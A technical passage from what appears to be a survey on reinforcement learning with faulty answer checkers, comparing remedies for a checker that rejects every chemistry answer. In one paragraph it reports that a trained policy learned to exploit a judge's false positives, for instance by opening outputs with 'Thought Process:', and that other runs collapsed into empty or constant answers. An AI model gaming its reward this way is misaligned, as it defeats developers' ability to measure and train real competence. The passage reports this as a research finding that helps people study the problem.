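Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer by FNR and of each rejected answer by FNR − 1. At an FNR of 20%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and −J for a wrong one, so the method trains the policy by making wrong answers less likely.

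If the forward correction uses chemistry's true false-negative rate of 100%, rejected chemistry answers get a weight of 0 and don't affect the update. If it uses the overall rate of 20%, every chemistry answer gets a weight of −0.8, whether right or wrong. The method doesn't subtract a group average by default, so these penalties stay in the update. They cancel on average, like the penalties from a batch-wide baseline, but they add noise that ordinary GRPO would not. The forward correction could therefore be slightly worse than no correction.

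Both corrections did well in an experiment where the error rate depended on the answer's format. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals or unboxed answers. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
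|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Faulty checker, no correction | 17.6% |
| Faulty checker, backward correction | 31.2% |
| Faulty checker, forward correction | 31.9% |

Even in the riskier formats, this checker accepted 55% of correct answers and had a J of 0.35, so the rewards already contained the information the policy needed.

It is less clear whether the corrections worked because they used the error rates. Training without the corrections left the model worse than it was before training, which is surprising when J is positive. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively changing the learning rate. The corrected runs also didn't divide by each group's standard deviation, because dividing would have cancelled the backward correction. Part of the gain may therefore come from a more stable update.

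### A second checker for rejected answers

A second checker does add information. Xu and colleagues built one called TinyV by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 159,000 mathematics answers, half of them correct. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, it outputs "True" or "False". During reinforcement learning, TinyV checks only the answers that the rule-based Prime Verifier has rejected. If TinyV accepts one, the policy gets the reward.

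The table shows how much adding TinyV changed the final scores of the two models trained on hard-to-check questions, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |

The largest gain with TinyV, from 58.64% to 68.68%, was on the benchmark of hard-to-check answers. Training took only 6% longer. A version of TinyV that reasoned before judging performed about as well, but a training run with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

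The scoring may have affected these comparisons. A language model graded the HardVerify-Math answers, and TinyV was trained on labels from language models. If these models make the same grading errors, some of the 10-point gain could come from wrong answers that they accept. Prime Verifier scored the other benchmarks, and it may have rejected correct answers written in forms that TinyV had rewarded.

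If the first checker rejects every chemistry answer, all of them go to the second checker, which alone determines the reward, so J in chemistry is the second checker's J. Using a judge with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, like the one Gupta and Joshi cite, as the second checker would raise J from 0 to about 0.5. But if 20% of the answers were correct, about 62% of the rewards would go to wrong answers, because there would be four times as many wrong answers as correct ones.

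A policy would still improve if a judge's false positives were random, but it can often learn to trigger them. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, the judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on mathematics, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. The risk may depend on the type of verifier. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues that the survey cites, a policy learned to exploit a verifier that writes out its judgement but not one that directly classifies answers.

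The second checker can also do harm in domains where the first one works. A rule-based mathematics checker accepts very few wrong answers, but a language model that reviews its rejections will wrongly overturn some of them. A developer could avoid this by using the second checker only in chemistry, but might then miss the first checker's faults in other domains.

#### Reviewing only some rejections

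Cai and colleagues used TinyV for *appeals*, in which it reviewed a random 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections. They compared several sources of reward on four models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
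| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone did worse than the rule-based checker for three of the four models, so recovering some false negatives isn't always worth the false positives that come with them. The judge alone did worse than the checker for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Appeals with the forward correction did best for all four, though that method also changes how the algorithm computes advantages.

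These were mathematics runs in which the rules already worked fairly well. In a rejected domain, even a poor judge could help because there is no existing signal to damage. But reviewing 10% of rejections would recover only a small part of the missing signal. If the second checker is perfect and the policy's accuracy is 20%, 83% of groups of eight would contain at least one reward when every rejection is reviewed, compared with only 15% when one in ten is.

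Appeals also provide the false-negative rate for the forward correction. The estimate divides the number of correct answers that were rejected, scaled up from the sample, by that number plus the number the rules accepted. In chemistry the rules accept nothing, so the estimate becomes almost exactly 1 as soon as one appeal succeeds. If the software calculated the rate for chemistry alone, each overturned answer would get a weight of +1 and every other answer 0. The policy could learn from these weights, but all the information would come from the second checker. An estimate for the whole batch would mostly reflect the other domains.

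#### Faults that both checkers share

A second checker can't help if it receives the same faulty input as the first. TinyV relies on Prime Verifier to extract the answer from the box. If the extraction step fails on every chemistry answer, TinyV never receives what the policy wrote. Both checkers also use the same answer key, so a wrong key is likely to cause errors in both.

Similar programs can share weaknesses too. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues used Math-Verify to review rejections. Math-Verify is the Hugging Face checker that rejected about half of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' test on general science. TinyV's training data came from mathematics, so we can't infer from its results how well it would judge chemistry answers.

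### Repairing the checker or the answer key

Repairing the fault is the most direct remedy, and a domain-wide fault may be easier to repair than scattered ones because it is more likely to have a single cause. If the software doesn't remove the box around chemistry answers, one change to the code restores the reward for every question. Small faults can cause many rejections even in ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi report that in Xin's audit of mathematics checkers, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures on forms it was meant to handle. In the same audit, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers.

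Wrong answer keys take more work to fix unless they all have the same simple error, such as a file in which the answers are shifted by one row. Otherwise, someone has to supply a correct answer to each question. A stronger language model can supply some of them, but the quality of the rewards then depends on how good that model is at chemistry.

Repairing tests can introduce new errors. In Rajan's study, some repaired tests rejected a known correct solution. A repair meant to remove false positives can therefore leave a task with almost no accepted answers.

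After a repair, the developer also needs to put back any questions that a filter removed while the checker was broken. Training can then continue with the current policy, which may be better or worse at chemistry than when the run began.

### Rewards without a checker

Some methods, such as VeriFree and RLPR, use the answer key without a separate checker. The policy first writes its reasoning for a question. As Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward then comes from the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer, so reasoning that makes that answer more likely gets a higher reward.

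For example, the probability of the reference answer might be 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after four different pieces of reasoning about one chemistry question. GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of about +1.73, −0.43, −0.65 and −0.65. This method can restore a signal in a domain where the checker rejects every answer, because the information about correctness comes from the answer key instead of the checker.

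It can also handle some differences in wording. If the key says "180 minutes" and the policy would normally write "3 hours", the probability of the exact key may be low whatever the reasoning. But it will probably be higher after sound reasoning than after a mistake, and that difference is enough for GRPO. Long answers are harder, because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities and can be close to 0 even when the reasoning is good. Averaging the token probabilities reduces this problem, but then words that any answer would contain can make up much of the reward.

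This approach still depends on the reference answer being correct, since a wrong one would reward reasoning that leads to it. The approach is also hard to apply to programming tasks, where many programs can be correct and the developer may have tests but no single reference solution. If the policy already assigns high probability to the reference answer before it starts to reason, all its reasoning gets a similar reward and it learns little.

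#### Majority votes

The policy's own answers can also replace the answer key. The software samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the answers that match it. If three of eight answers to a chemistry question are "0.25 mol" and the other five are all different from one another, the three matching answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. This produces a nonzero update even if the original checker rejects all eight.

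A majority vote over the policy's own answers contains some information about correctness, because correct answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. But it adds no information that wasn't already in the policy. If the policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time, training will tend to favour the correct one. If those figures are reversed, the vote rewards the wrong answer, and training will tend to eliminate the correct one.

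If training on one question doesn't affect answers to others, majority voting can therefore raise accuracy only to about the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start. In the study of agreement among answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, this share was about 74% on the MATH-500 benchmark and 27% on AIME 2024. In a hard domain, majority voting could easily do more harm than a checker that rejects every answer and so produces no update.

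Training can also collapse in long runs. A policy that answers "0" to every question gets the maximum reward because its answers always match. The rewards within each group are then all equal, so they give it no incentive to return to solving the problem. Stopping early, or mixing in questions with reliable rewards, might reduce the risk. The vote also requires software that detects equivalent answers. If that was the faulty part of the original checker, the new reward may have the same fault.

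### Occasional verdicts from a reliable verifier

A reliable verifier may be practical to use at only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested alternating between a faulty verifier and the ground-truth verifier, but only for false positives. In that setting, training with the faulty verifier can reinforce bad behavior that training with the ground-truth verifier then has to undo. In a rejected domain, steps with the faulty verifier provide no signal, so they don't directly undo what the policy has learned.

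A rough calculation shows what alternation might achieve there. In a hypothetical run of 500 steps, each step has 64 questions with 4 rollouts per question, and a tenth of the questions are chemistry. If the ground-truth verifier gives the rewards at every tenth step, it covers 50 steps and about 320 chemistry questions. If the policy's accuracy on them is 20%, about 59% of the groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers, so the policy would get about 190 useful chemistry groups instead of none. A perfect checker at every step would supply about 1,900.

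The model would therefore learn chemistry at about a tenth of the normal speed. The mathematics updates between chemistry steps could help or hurt that learning. The speed is an estimate, and no one appears to have tested alternation on a rejected domain.

If the developer already knows that chemistry is the problem, it is better to use the ground-truth verifier for every chemistry answer at every step than for every answer at one step in ten. Chemistry makes up a tenth of the run, so both plans require 12,800 verdicts. Checking only chemistry would give that domain its full signal and leave the other domains to their own checkers.

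### Teaching with examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward, because it trains the policy to make every example answer more likely. Han and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving every token in the example an advantage of 1. Fine-tuning on correct chemistry solutions would therefore teach the policy some chemistry even if the checker rejected every answer.

Razin and colleagues found in 2023 that a short period of fine-tuning could revive reinforcement learning on questions where it had stalled. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on just 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

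In those experiments, the reward function could score better answers higher, so once fine-tuning led the model to produce them, reinforcement learning could reinforce them. In a rejected domain, the rewards are still all 0 after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises chemistry accuracy from 20% to 35%, reinforcement learning on the chemistry questions won't raise it further.

Razin and colleagues' result is more relevant when a checker rejects every answer the policy gives in a domain but could accept others. If the checker accepts one format unfamiliar to the policy, a few examples could teach the policy to use it. The policy would then start to receive rewards, and reinforcement learning could use them to train it further.

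The gains from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may also fade as updates from mathematics weaken what the policy learned from the chemistry examples. A KL penalty on the chemistry questions could protect those gains if its reference model is the fine-tuned version, but using the model from before fine-tuning would pull the policy away from what it has just learned. Mixing chemistry examples into the rest of the run would keep providing some useful signal.

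Developers have to get the training examples without relying on the faulty checker. They often sample many answers from a model and keep the ones a checker accepts, but this would leave them with no examples in a domain where the checker rejects every answer.

### Learning from a stronger model

*Distill Where You Fail* introduces RSTG, a method that seems well suited to a rejected domain. RSTG uses a stronger *teacher* model to help the policy, or *student*, when every answer in a group gets a reward of 0, and it uses GRPO as usual for other groups.

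Part of RSTG is *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses each token. The token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi^*(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t),$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −2.30. RSTG applies this only to tokens where the student is uncertain or the two models disagree strongly. It also fine-tunes the student on correct solutions that the teacher wrote in advance.

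The method improved on GRPO in tests with working checkers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the average score rose from 51.57% to 55.39% on four mathematics benchmarks and from 60.03% to 67.11% on two programming benchmarks.

Whether RSTG would help in a rejected domain depends on which checker scores the teacher. RSTG multiplies the distillation advantages for each question by the share of the teacher's eight answers that were marked correct. If the checker that rejects the student's chemistry answers also scores the teacher, that share is 0 for every chemistry question, which makes the advantages 0 too. The fine-tuning part also fails, because none of the teacher's solutions count as correct. RSTG would then send all the chemistry questions to the teacher, and the student would learn nothing from them.

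Without that weight, distillation doesn't require verdicts. When Han and colleagues tested distillation on its own, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.08% to 32.29%, close to the 34.79% that GRPO achieved with a checker. A Qwen2.5 student improved much less, from 4.58% to 6.67%, though GRPO reached only 6.04% there. Distillation from a good teacher can therefore make up for much of a missing reward, at least in mathematics.

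The weight still serves a purpose. When Han and colleagues tried distillation on different parts of their data, it worked best on questions that the student always failed and the teacher always solved, which made up only 3.63% of the total. A broken checker can't identify these questions because it makes the student appear to fail every chemistry question. Unweighted distillation would therefore push the student toward the teacher even on questions where the student was right and the teacher was wrong.

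A developer could keep the weight by scoring the teacher with a different verifier or with human experts. This would take far fewer verdicts than scoring the student throughout training, because the teacher doesn't change and only has to be scored once. For 1,000 chemistry questions with eight teacher answers each, 8,000 verdicts would be enough for the whole run.
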